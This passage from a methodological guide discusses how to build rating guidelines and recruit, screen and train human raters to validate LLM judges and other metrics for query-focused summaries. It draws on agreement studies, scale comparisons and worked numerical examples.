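2. Take the summary's statements as true, except for a statement that the source lacks an answer.
3. Fail the summary if any part of the query has no answer. Naming the topic or restating the question is not an answer.
4. If the query asks for main or key points, check the summary against the team's list. An invented point does not make up for a missing one.
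5. If the query is ambiguous, pass a summary that answers any one reasonable reading.
6. If the summary reports that the source lacks an answer, search the source. Accept this as an answer if it is correct, and fail the summary if it is not.
7. Fail the summary if more than half its sentences do not help to answer the query.
8. Fail the summary if it breaks a limit on length, format or scope.
9. Give each failed summary a code: N for no answer, P for partial, X for extra matter, or L for a broken limit.

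### The riSum study

Skopek and colleagues measured how well people agree on adherence and how well metrics match their judgments. To build their 2023 dataset, riSum, they took 100 documents of roughly 100 to 500 words from ten existing collections, including emails, news articles, Reddit posts, and restaurant and business reviews. GPT-4 wrote three instructions for each document, giving 300 document-instruction pairs. Three models (GPT-3.5 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2) each responded to every pair, producing 900 answers.

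At least three people from a pool of 14 rated each answer. They first decided whether it followed the instruction (yes or no), considering the required format and specific focus. They then rated it from 1 to 5. The average share of "yes" ratings was 81% and 85% for the two PaLM 2 models and 94% for GPT-3.5.

Krippendorff's alpha over the whole set was 0.54 for the yes/no question and 0.11 for the 1–5 question. The formula is:

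alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

About 87% of the yes/no ratings were "yes", so two ratings drawn at random would differ about 23% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). An alpha of 0.54 means that two raters of the same answer differed about 11% of the time, but they agreed mostly on passes. If one rater failed an answer, the chance that a second rater also failed it was only about 60%. A team that wants to know whether a metric catches bad summaries would need to settle many disputes before using such labels.

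riSum shows that raters with this guideline agreed moderately well on whether an answer followed the instruction, but poorly on how well it did so. The gap between the two alphas can't be attributed to the number of scale points alone, because the questions and calculations also differed. For the 1–5 rating, the guideline also mentioned main points, detail, clarity, concision and accuracy, so two raters could agree that an answer followed the instruction and still differ on whether it was detailed enough for a 5. Every yes/no mismatch counts the same, but on the 1–5 scale the researchers squared the differences, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. When they calculated alpha separately for each document-instruction pair and averaged the results, the gap was smaller (0.62 and 0.32). To isolate the effect of the scale, a study would have to ask raters the same question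 on both scales.

The researchers then compared the metrics with the majority yes/no verdict, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen answer that passed higher than one that failed, so guessing gives 50%.

| Metric | AUC |
|---|---|
| Large PaLM 2 judge, average of seven ratings | 81.7% |
| ROUGE, with reference summaries by GPT-4 | 79.5% |
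| BLEURT (a trained similarity metric), with reference summaries by GPT-4 | 78.5% |
| Textual entailment model | 71.9% |
| ROUGE, with reference summaries by large PaLM 2 | 71.1% |
| Small PaLM 2 judge, average of seven ratings | 67.2% |
| Three large PaLM 2 judges that discuss each answer | 67.1% |
| Word count | 42.2% |

The top three are too close to rank, since the standard errors are almost 2 points. But ROUGE did this well only when GPT-4 had first written an answer to every instruction. Asking the judge to explain its ratings lowered its AUC to 75.0%.

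The choice of reference also affected which model looked best. ROUGE with references written by PaLM 2 disagreed with the raters about the best answer in 48% of cases, and in 93% of those cases its picks included an answer from a PaLM 2 model. Some of this is expected because two of the three answers always came from PaLM 2, but the corresponding figure for an LLM judge based on untuned PaLM 2 was only 56%.

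These documents were all short, and GPT-4 wrote each instruction with access to the document, so the documents probably answered nearly all of the instructions. Agreement could well be lower for employees' own questions about long reports.

### Splitting the verdict into yes/no questions

A rater or an LLM judge can answer several narrow questions instead of giving one broad verdict. For the query "By how much did late deliveries at Leeds fall in March, and why?", the questions might be whether the summary gives the size of the fall, whether it gives a reason or reports that there is none, and whether it keeps to Leeds and March.

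Google sells a metric that works this way for summaries of conversations. According to Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation metrics*, the Gemini model turns the customer's instructions into questions and answers each one with true or false and a reason. If the instruction is to name the product being returned, the question is whether the summary names it. If the instruction allows only certain values, such as "Sunny" or "Cloudy", a summary that adds descriptive text fails. Google Cloud tells customers that a question that misses their goal is a sign that the instruction is unclear. The metric scores accuracy and completeness separately from adherence, so its adherence score covers less than the guideline above, under which a summary also fails if it omits part of the answer.

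Most of the evidence for checklists concerns agreement between judges. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote yes/no questions for each of the four qualities in SummEval, then used GPT-4o to add more questions and filter the set. Twelve LLMs answered the questions, and a summary's score was the share of "yes" answers. Alpha between the judges was 0.48, compared with 0.09 for G-Eval, which gives each quality a single score from 1 to 5. All 12 judges' scores also correlated better with SummEval's human ratings than they did under G-Eval, though the gain was 0.03 or less for four of them. In *OpenBioRQ*, which used checklists written for individual questions, fixing the list before grading raised the correlation between LLM judges from 0.35 to 0.82. As with human raters, close agreement does not show that the judges are right.

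There is less evidence on human raters. SummEval's own experts had agreed poorly on relevance. When three people applied Lee and colleagues' relevance checklist to 100 summaries, they reached a kappa of 0.53, which is still only moderate. The checklist also covers relevance to the article, not to a query. The raters for *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.784 after calibration exercises, but they compared pairs of summaries for general quality. Raters may agree more on very concrete items. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), the three groups agreed on 85% of judgements about whether 17 rheumatology papers met a standard reporting checklist. None of these figures can replace a pilot with the company's own queries.

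Checklists do not always improve a metric. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of generating them, each with eight judge models. Using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent significantly improved results in 20 of the 48 combinations when the judge compared two responses, and in none when it scored one response at a time. The scoring test had only 250 responses, and human raters had not agreed closely on them, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. No method of generating checklists was best throughout, which makes it hard to choose among the ten ready-made configurations in *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit for checklist-based evaluation.

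Detailed criteria don't guarantee agreement with human ratings either. In *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, Donati, Savino and Torroni gave 24 models a rubric with sub-criteria for each of five qualities. They compared the models' scores for 50 Italian news summaries with one expert's scores. The highest overall rank correlation was 0.28, although the abstract reports 0.6 to 0.7 for criteria such as relevance.

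A pass/fail verdict depends as much on how the answers are combined as on the questions themselves. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a chatbot's reply scored 0.88 even though the judge answered "no" to whether each sentence related directly to the topic, because the seven other answers, on matters such as grammar and tone, were all "yes". Averaging the answers this way would let a fluent summary pass without answering the query. The team should instead mark the essential questions and fail the summary if the answer to any of them is "no". It should also keep the list short, since each extra question adds a chance of wrongly failing a summary, as each extra sentence does.

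Google Cloud warns that Gemini might not accurately verify instructions about grammar, such as "write in the past tense", so its adherence score may be wrong when a query includes them. If the company's queries include such instructions, raters should record adherence to them separately, so that the team can see how often the metric gets it wrong.

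## Pass/fail ratings compared with finer scales

Both guidelines so far end in a pass/fail verdict, although much of the research uses finer scales, such as SummEval's ratings from 1 to 5. The main argument for pass/fail is that the company must either show a summary to an employee or hold it back, and a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't determine which to do. Pass/fail ratings also make the arithmetic easy. If 180 of 200 summaries pass, the pass rate is 90%, and a metric can make only two kinds of mistake: passing a summary that the raters failed, or failing one that they passed. With a 1–5 scale, the team first has to decide whether giving a 4 instead of a 5 is as bad a mistake as giving a 2 instead of a 3.

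Pass/fail also removes disputes over neighbouring points. For *Autorubric* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash assess 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on several criteria. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria such as helpfulness. On those four, 85% to 93% of its ratings were within one step of the label, so most of its mistakes were near misses. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking types of scale from these results, since only one criterion was yes/no and each measured something different. Kappa was higher for naturalness, a graded criterion, than for factual accuracy (0.72 against 0.64), because the version of kappa for graded scales gives credit for near misses.

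The cost of a two-way verdict is that it drops how serious the faults are, how many there are, and how sure the rater was. Suppose the company tries two systems on the same 100 queries, and the raters apply the hallucination guideline:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with no fault | 85 | 85 |
| Summaries with only harmless faults, such as adding the county to "Leeds" | 14 | 3 |
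| Summaries with a fault that could mislead the reader | 1 | 12 |

Both systems have a pass rate of 85%, but System B would mislead employees 12 times as often.

### The pass line

The *pass line* is the point at which faults become bad enough to fail a summary. If the company moved the line so that harmless faults passed, System A's pass rate would rise from 85% to 99% and System B's from 85% to 88% on the same summaries. A pass rate therefore means little unless readers know where the line is, and two teams can compare their rates only if they use the same line.

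*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that show the effect on real output. Its benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, all written by people, for judging the long reports that "deep research" systems produce. An LLM judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and the score is a weighted share of the criteria. Sharma and colleagues calculated the score once with half credit for "partially satisfied" and once with none. The last column below is derived from the other two, since full credit adds twice as much as half credit.

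| System | No credit for "partially" | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 61.5% | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 59.7% | 66.4% | 73.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 48.7% | 56.6% | 64.5% |

The systems stay in the same order, but each one's score changes by 12 to 16 points, far more than the gap between the top two.

A team could collect finer scores and choose the pass/fail line afterwards. It could then try several lines on the same ratings, but the line it chose would depend on the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five LLMs score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers and with or without fractions. They rescaled every score to between 0 and 1 and divided that range into equal thirds. Changing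 a single feature of the scale moved about 20% of texts into a different third, and giving the models a detailed rubric did not help. If LLM judges treat summaries similarly, a team can't assume that a cut-off of 4 out of 5 is equivalent to 8 out of 10.

### Do fewer grades improve agreement?

Sharma and colleagues also compared the LLM judges with nine human experts on 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1. For each grade, *precision* is the share of the judge's verdicts of that grade that the experts share, and *recall* is the share of the experts' verdicts of that grade that the judge reproduces. The two combine as follows:

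F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each grade, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. Across three judges and three systems, macro F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and from 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the verdicts more discriminating.

The first half of that conclusion may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The two-grade figures come from counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", and merging grades raises agreement mechanically. Here is an invented set of 100 verdicts:

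| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: satisfied** | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| **Experts: partially** | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| **Experts: not satisfied** | 2 | 8 | 20 |

The judge and the experts agree on 66 of the 100 cases. If "partially" and "not satisfied" are merged into one grade, the 14 cases in which one side chose "partially" and the other "not satisfied" become agreements, raising the total to 80 and macro F1 from 0.59 to 0.80. That is about the size of the gain in the benchmark, although no verdict has changed. Merging grades can never lower raw agreement, because matching verdicts still match, but agreement corrected for chance can fall. Chance agreement is also higher with fewer grades, since a judge that picks at random agrees half the time with two grades and a third of the time with three.

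The second half of the conclusion doesn't follow. Merged verdicts contain less information than the originals, so they can't separate good reports from bad ones any better than the originals do. The two-grade F1 is still the right figure for a team that only needs to know whether a criterion is fully satisfied.

The wording of the criteria made a similar difference in the same benchmark. When an LLM expanded and rephrased the experts' criteria, two-grade F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Short examples in the criteria raised F1 by one to three points. A team with limited time would probably gain more from improving its guideline than from debating the number of grades.

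A fairer test has people rate the same texts separately on each scale. *GENIE* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) did this with one model's answers to 360 questions. Three crowd workers rated each answer on a yes/no scale and on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the exercise was repeated on three weekdays. Both scales gave broadly stable results, though averaged five-point ratings varied slightly less from day to day. This is the most direct comparison, but it concerns short answers rather than summaries, and it measured the stability of the model's overall score, not whether raters agreed on each answer. It is hard to isolate the effect of the scale on agreement about single texts from this study, as it is from riSum, where alpha was much higher for the yes/no question than for the 1–5 rating.

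*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges matched people best on a scale of 0–5, but it didn't test pass/fail ratings. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study compared the students' average scores with the LLMs' averages, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). An ICC of 1 means identical scores, and consistently generous scoring lowers the ICC even if the judge ranks the items correctly.

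| Scale | ICC, all 150 items | ICC, 25 items from SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 |

Li and colleagues did not test a two-point scale, so their result doesn't show whether pass/fail is better or worse than 0–5. The three scales they tested differed in their range of numbers. Raters could use fractions on all three, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the result isn't really about the number of grades either. The advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is also small, and it varied by benchmark. The 0–100 scale did best on a benchmark of sentence similarity, and 0–10 did best on one of open-ended questions. On the SummEval items, the average gap between the students' and the LLMs' scores was slightly smaller on 0–100 than on 0–5.

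Finer scores from an LLM judge can also look more precise than they are. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judges rated the same response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. Different responses also often tied, so the extra scale points did little to separate good responses from bad ones.

None of this shows that raters are more reliable with only two options. Jo and colleagues reach a similar view of survey research, where studies disagree on whether scales with more points are better. The reason to use pass/fail has to come from the decision the company needs to make.

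### When both verdicts are defensible

The harder Leeds example, "The share of late deliveries fell by a third after the warehouse introduced new scanners", showed that two careful raters can reach opposite verdicts for good reasons. A single rater may also find both verdicts reasonable and have to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this affects a validation study.

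They distinguish two ways of asking for a rating. Under *forced choice*, the rater picks one verdict. Under *response-set* rating, the rater marks every verdict that is reasonable, which for pass/fail means "pass", "fail" or both. Forced choice squeezes these three possibilities into two. Leaving aside slips of attention, which Guerdan and colleagues model separately, the result for one summary is:

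share of raters who record "fail" = share who accept only "fail" + *f* × share who accept both

Here *f* is how often a rater who accepts both verdicts picks "fail". It depends as much on the rater's habits, such as giving a summary the benefit of the doubt, as on the summary. Suppose 30% of raters record "fail". It could be that 30% accept only "fail" and the rest accept only "pass". It could also be that 10% accept only "fail", 40% accept both, and half of that 40% pick "fail". The recorded votes are the same in both cases, but in the second, half of all raters consider "fail" reasonable.

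A judge has habits of its own, and if they differ from the raters', the comparison can put the wrong judge first. In this invented example, the raters and both judges can mark "either":

| Summaries | Raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sound ones | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 20 doubtful ones | Either; "pass" when forced | Either; "fail" when forced | Either; "pass" when forced |
| 10 with obvious errors | Fail | Fail | Fail |
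| 10 with subtle errors | Fail | Fail | Pass |

When raters and judges must choose a single verdict for each summary, Judge A agrees with the raters on 80 summaries and Judge B on 90, so the company would choose Judge B. But Judge A differs from the raters only in how it breaks ties, which the company could correct with a rule, while Judge B misses half the bad summaries. If raters and judges instead mark every verdict they consider reasonable, Judge A agrees with the raters on all 100 summaries and Judge B still agrees on 90.

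Guerdan and colleagues used 11 existing rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs to test how often this happens. In the worst case, the standard method selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one their method selected. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version with eight judges, describes the experiments in more detail. The tasks covered qualities such as relevance, fluency and factual consistency, and some used SummEval. Each judge rated every item ten times under both forced choice and response-set instructions.

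The human ratings in these datasets were all forced choices, so nobody knew which other verdicts the raters would have accepted. The researchers simulated these missing verdicts using β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. For a range of β values, they found which judge scored best on each measure of agreement, then tested that judge on two practical tasks, deciding which outputs to block and estimating what share of outputs has a given property.

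The judges broke ties differently, and their own values of β for fluency in SummEval ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on one agreement measure for that task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Such reversals were common, but in a textual entailment task the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa was also the best at the practical job.

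Guerdan and colleagues recommend the mean squared error between response sets. For each summary, this measure takes the share of raters who accept "pass" and the share who accept "fail", subtracts the judge's corresponding shares, squares the two differences and adds them. If all the raters accept "pass" and 40% also accept "fail", while the judge accepts "pass" in 90% of its runs and "fail" in 10%, the error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. Selecting judges by this measure worked better than selecting them by any forced-choice measure at all values of β. The comparison favored it, though, because the researchers also scored the two practical jobs against response sets.

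We don't know how large the problem is with real raters, because the study assumed values of β instead of measuring them. A detailed guideline should make it smaller. In VeriGray, for example, under 1% of summary sentences stayed ambiguous once raters had precise categories. Similarly, Guerdan and colleagues first recommend telling raters what to do when both verdicts seem reasonable, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe". If that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets for all items. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset and use them to estimate how raters break ties. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete response sets. When only forced-choice ratings are available, they advise comparing the full spread of human votes with the spread of the judge's repeated verdicts, not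 just the two majority verdicts.

### Recording doubt and severity

Raters need separate labels for two situations that a single "unsure" option would mix. A rater may understand the summary and source well and still find both verdicts defensible, or may be unable to judge, for example because the relevant appendix is missing. More searching or a better file can fix the second problem.

The team must also decide how to count the unsure cases. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets an LLM judge answer "cannot assess", and the user chooses whether to leave those answers out, give them partial credit or count them against the text. If raters pass 150 of 200 summaries, fail 30 and mark 20 as unsure, for example, the pass rate is 83% without the unsure cases, 80% if they get half credit and 75% if they count as fails. Raters can also use "unsure" to avoid hard decisions, and the company most needs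 to know how the metric behaves on those cases.

It is better to require a verdict and add a tick box for "a careful colleague could defend the other verdict". The hallucination guideline already has raters choose the verdict they would defend and add "borderline", so it only needs to define "borderline" this way. With at most one extra tick, each rating then records both a forced choice and a response set, meaning the verdicts a careful rater could defend. The judge's prompt should require the same two answers. If raters tick the box often in the pilot, the guideline probably needs another rule.

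The team should keep the raters' separate votes after settling the reference label, because they also contain information about doubt. Three pass/fail votes can produce four results, from no fails to three, and a summary that one rater failed differs from one that nobody failed. Three ratings from 1 to 5 can produce 13 different averages. The larger number isn't automatically an advantage, because the number of possible scores itself affects the correlation between a judge and human raters, even when the scale stays the same, as *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) demonstrates with SummEval.

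The spreadsheet already shows the number of faults, since raters check each sentence, but severity needs another column. The guideline's codes record only the type of fault, and a contradiction can be less serious than a misleading omission. For each failed sentence, the rater could write "serious" if a reader who believed it might make a wrong decision, and "minor" otherwise. The claim that new scanners cut late deliveries by a third is serious, because managers will soon decide whether to extend the trial. The added county is minor. The severity grade should not affect the verdict, so that a dispute over severity never changes a reference label.

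A pass/fail rating is probably enough. In *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* (2021), evaluators graded summaries as coherent, with minor errors or with major errors. They chose "coherent" 91.67% of the time and "major errors" only 1.67% of the time. This imbalance made Krippendorff's alpha low, because a few disagreements lower it sharply when nearly all the ratings are the same. More levels would split the small number of failures into even smaller groups.

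A sentence of explanation preserves still more detail. The practitioner Hamel Husain, whose advice Willison (2024) summarises, warns against 1–5 scores. He prefers to have one expert answer yes or no to whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and write a critique each time. His advice comes from practice, not an experiment, but there is some evidence that written reasons can restore detail later. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* describes a 2023 method that uses raters' explanations to convert their four-category ratings into scores from 0 to 100. The scores distinguished between answers placed in the same category for different reasons, and the raters' scores correlated with one another as well as their original ratings had.

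When raters record how serious each fault is, the company can also check which failures a metric misses. Raters failed 15 of System B's summaries, 12 of them for serious faults. A metric that catches 12 of the 15 has a sensitivity of 80%, whether the three it misses are the harmless ones or ones that would mislead an employee.

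## Recruiting, screening and training the raters

Raters applying the hallucination guideline will fail sound sentences if they stop looking for evidence too soon, and will pass invented ones if they skim. Readers of published studies often can't tell how researchers guarded against these errors. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an LLM to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The recruitment method was available for 90% of the tasks, but the guidelines were available for only 34%, and training was mentioned for only 19%. Studies that used ratings to evaluate a model gave less detail than studies that built a dataset.

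### Kinds of rater

The company with the internal reports has four main groups to choose from:

| | Knowledge of the subject | Cost | Independence | Resemblance to the readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the metric | Varies | Staff time | Low | Low |
| Employees who use the reports | High | Staff time | High, if they had no part in building the system | High |
| Outside experts | High in their own field | High fees | High | Moderate |
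| Crowd workers | Unknown until tested | Low fees | High, unless they use an LLM | Low |

A metric's developers know the rating guideline best, but they also know which errors the metric tends to catch, and they benefit if it does well. So they are more useful for drafting the guideline and preparing test items than for rating summaries.

In-house staff can rate independently of the metric if the team plans for it. In *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (2026), a study of automatic checks on trade-finance documents, three experienced in-house examiners agreed on the rules, marked each requirement pass or fail, and reviewed one another's verdicts. None of the labels came from the automatic verifier. However, each reviewer saw a colleague's verdict first, so the study had no independent second verdicts from which to calculate agreement.

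Employees may also know too much. Someone who works at the Leeds warehouse may pass a sentence about the scanners because they know it is true, without noticing that it isn't in the report. The guideline's rule on line numbers helps prevent this.

Expertise doesn't make up for a lack of searching either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. The specialists had chosen the research questions, from fields they had published in. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of those contained a planted error. The specialists got only 60.8% of the tests right, so they must have missed at least about 24% of the planted errors, even if they wrongly rejected every sound claim in the tests. Their task was harder than checking a summary, because they had to search the wider literature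 rather than one source. But checking a summary against a 300-page report also takes a lot of searching, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

Experts also disagree with one another. The domain experts who checked claims for *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, reached an alpha of only 0.39 on the test set, so senior experts settled the labels. Because the raters had recorded their reasoning, the researchers could trace the sources of disagreement.

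Crowd workers are people who do short paid tasks through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers repeated labelling tasks from published papers. Agreement between LLMs and the human coders was close to the coders' agreement with one another, on both easy and hard tasks. The crowd workers' agreement with the coders was consistently lower.

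The low price of crowd work can be misleading in a validation study because it leaves out the harm done by wrong labels. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared crowd workers with local raters on whether "they" refers to one person or several. The local raters were right 80.8% of the time, more often than even the crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English. The crowd workers were still cheaper, at $40.98 per 100 answers and $59.82 per 100 correct answers. But nobody knows which labels are wrong, and each wrong label can make the metric look mistaken when it is right.

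The best raters for the company are employees who read such reports and work outside the team that built the system. They resemble the readers, and confidential reports can stay within the company. If two raters each spend 15 minutes on every summary, rating 200 summaries takes 100 hours. This would cost $3,000 at $30 an hour, the rate for the postgraduate raters in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*.

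### Screening the candidates

Crowd platforms let a team restrict who can take a task, usually by requiring a minimum number of completed tasks and a minimum approval rate, but this is a weak filter. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinions on Reddit, required 1,000 completed tasks and 98% approval on MTurk, and still found prolific workers who labelled posts at random or followed a fixed pattern without reading. According to the researchers, careless workers keep high approval rates because clients hesitate to reject bad work, since workers may retaliate with bad reviews.

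A test on the task itself gives better information about raters than their approval rates do. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tried a two-stage test on 200 MTurk workers, all with approval rates of at least 99%. In the first stage, candidates read definitions and examples of six qualities, including faithfulness, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then gave a yes or no for each quality on three summaries, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. One document contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 candidates missed. Only 26 of the 200 made no more than one mistake.

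The second stage tested endurance: workers spent about an hour rating 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the important information. Twelve people finished. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker kept.

The researchers then gave the 12 workers a new task, which was to compare summaries with a reference summary, and eight completed it. Their alpha was 0.53, against 0.08 for 276 workers who had not taken the test. Yet on 50 questions that experts had also answered, the selected workers' answers had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts'. The 95% confidence interval was −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could have been anywhere from strongly negative to fairly strongly positive. GPT-4's correlation with the experts on the same questions was 0.83.

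The test found consistent raters, but the study could not show that they were correct, perhaps partly because of the test's design. The first stage compared candidates with experts on only three summaries, and the second required candidates to finish the task but not to rate accurately. The three researchers who also did the endurance task agreed with one another less than the best pairs of workers did, which also suggests that high agreement does not always reflect expertise.

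For *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020), Wallace, Saha and colleagues used the freelance site Upwork to recruit people with medical training to judge whether machine-written summaries of clinical trials agreed with the conclusions of human reviewers. One of the researchers, a doctor, first rated 50 summaries, and three candidates rated the same 50. Two of them gave uniformly high scores, even to summaries that blatantly contradicted the human conclusion. The third reached a kappa of 0.535 with the doctor on factual agreement and then rated 500 summaries for about $1,500.

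The doctor later rated another 50 of those summaries, and kappa was 0.04. The doctor's scores averaged 1.62 points higher on a five-point scale. The doctor reviewed the large differences and considered most of them reasonable. In many cases, the human-written conclusion reported a lack of reliable evidence but hinted at a possible benefit, and the instructions did not cover summaries that left out the hint. Both raters still ranked the systems in broadly the same order, so the ratings remained useful for comparing systems. They would have been much less useful for estimating a pass rate, because with a gap of 1.62 points, one rater could pass many summaries that the other would fail.

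The two rejected candidates also show why a screening test needs plenty of bad summaries. If 17 of 20 test summaries deserve to pass, a candidate who passes everything scores 85%. With ten good and ten bad summaries, the same candidate scores 50%. The company could require at least eight correct verdicts in each group. That cut-off is arbitrary, but it would exclude anyone who passes everything or fails everything.

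For specialised sources, a team may also need to test candidates' background knowledge. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) required candidates to answer at least seven of ten background questions correctly before they rated videos explaining a research paper. Such a test shows whether people can understand the source, but not whether they will read it carefully.

### Training, pilot and checks

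Training can start with a worked example, such as the one about the Leeds warehouse, followed by a pilot in which the raters judge about 20 summaries separately and then compare their reasons. Some disagreements come from slips, as when one rater overlooked a line in the source, and more practice may fix these. Others come from gaps in the guideline, as with the unmentioned hint of benefit in the medical study, and need a new rule or example. The team should test the revised guideline on fresh summaries, since raters will remember their earlier answers, and repeat this until new gaps become rare. The main study should exclude all the pilot summaries.

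Raters can also lose concentration after a good start. An *attention check* is an item with an answer obvious to anyone who reads it. In the study of book-length summaries, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework*, hidden checks made up 5% to 10% of the items given to MTurk workers, and the researchers rejected submissions that failed them. Obvious checks catch people who click at random but not people who skim. To catch skimmers, the team can plant subtler errors in sound summaries, for example by changing "may have contributed" to "contributed". Ten such items among the company's 200 summaries would show whether each rater was still looking for errors, though the team must leave them out of the results.

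Another common check is to compare each rater with the others. *Brexit Means Brexit* measured how often each worker's label matched the majority of the seven other people who labelled the same post. After the worst workers were removed and the posts were labelled again, the agreement scores for two batches rose from 0.75 and 0.71 to 0.87 and 0.91. There was other evidence of carelessness in that case, but removing people who disagree will generally raise agreement whether or not they were wrong. This measure can't distinguish a careless rater from one who notices a subtle contradiction that everyone else missed. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answer.

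A fixed fee per summary encourages raters to rush, so an hourly rate is safer for long sources. Candidates should also be paid properly for the screening stage. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for their first stage, which by their own figures worked out at $2 an hour, and most candidates earned nothing more. *M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific claims, paid an average of $14 an hour to 92 people with relevant graduate degrees, recruited through Prolific. It also used different people to verify claims and to rate explanations, so that one task would not influence the other. The company could likewise use different raters for its hallucination and adherence guidelines, or have the same raters apply them in separate rounds. Otherwise, a rater who has just found an invented date may struggle to assume it is true when judging adherence.

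### The hotel-highlights study

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, took many of these precautions and still got poor-quality ratings. They studied "hotel highlights", very short summaries that an LLM writes from hotel descriptions and reviews to help travellers choose. The raters looked for three types of error: information that was missing from the description, taken out of context, or contradicted by the description. Promotional phrases such as "a local gem" did not count as errors.

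The researchers ran three pilots, then recruited 124 native English speakers through Prolific, all with approval rates above 90%. Each person marked the errors in eight highlights and also received two attention checks. Two people marked each of the 496 highlights. The base rate was £8 an hour, and a bonus for passing the checks raised it to £12.60. The exercise cost almost £800, including the pilots.

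Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which was a highlight mentioning views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Besides missing errors like this one, workers often marked errors that were not there. In-house experts reviewed 60 of the marks, 20 for each type of error, and found no error in 32. Of the 28 real errors, 13 were unlikely to lead to complaints, 13 might lead to complaints, and two were serious enough that a client might ask for compensation.

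False marks were more common for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find a piece of information marked it as an error, although the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Such labels would make even a perfect metric look bad, because it would flag only 28 of those 60 marks and appear to miss the other 32. The experts reviewed only what the workers had marked, so nobody knows how many real errors the workers overlooked.

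The most widely quoted results on metrics come from different ratings, collected in an earlier project. In that project, 30 people judged each of 120 highlights, and 19 to 22 judgements per highlight remained after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check. The researchers then correlated each metric with the share of people who found a hallucination. A recent textual entailment model had a correlation of 0.67, and a simple count of words shared with the hotel description had one of 0.63. An older entailment model reached only 0.08, so the type of metric mattered less than the particular model.

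Word overlap probably does well here because highlights are short. "Hudson River" stands out if the description never mentions it. A long report contains so many words that an invented claim could easily consist of words from the source.

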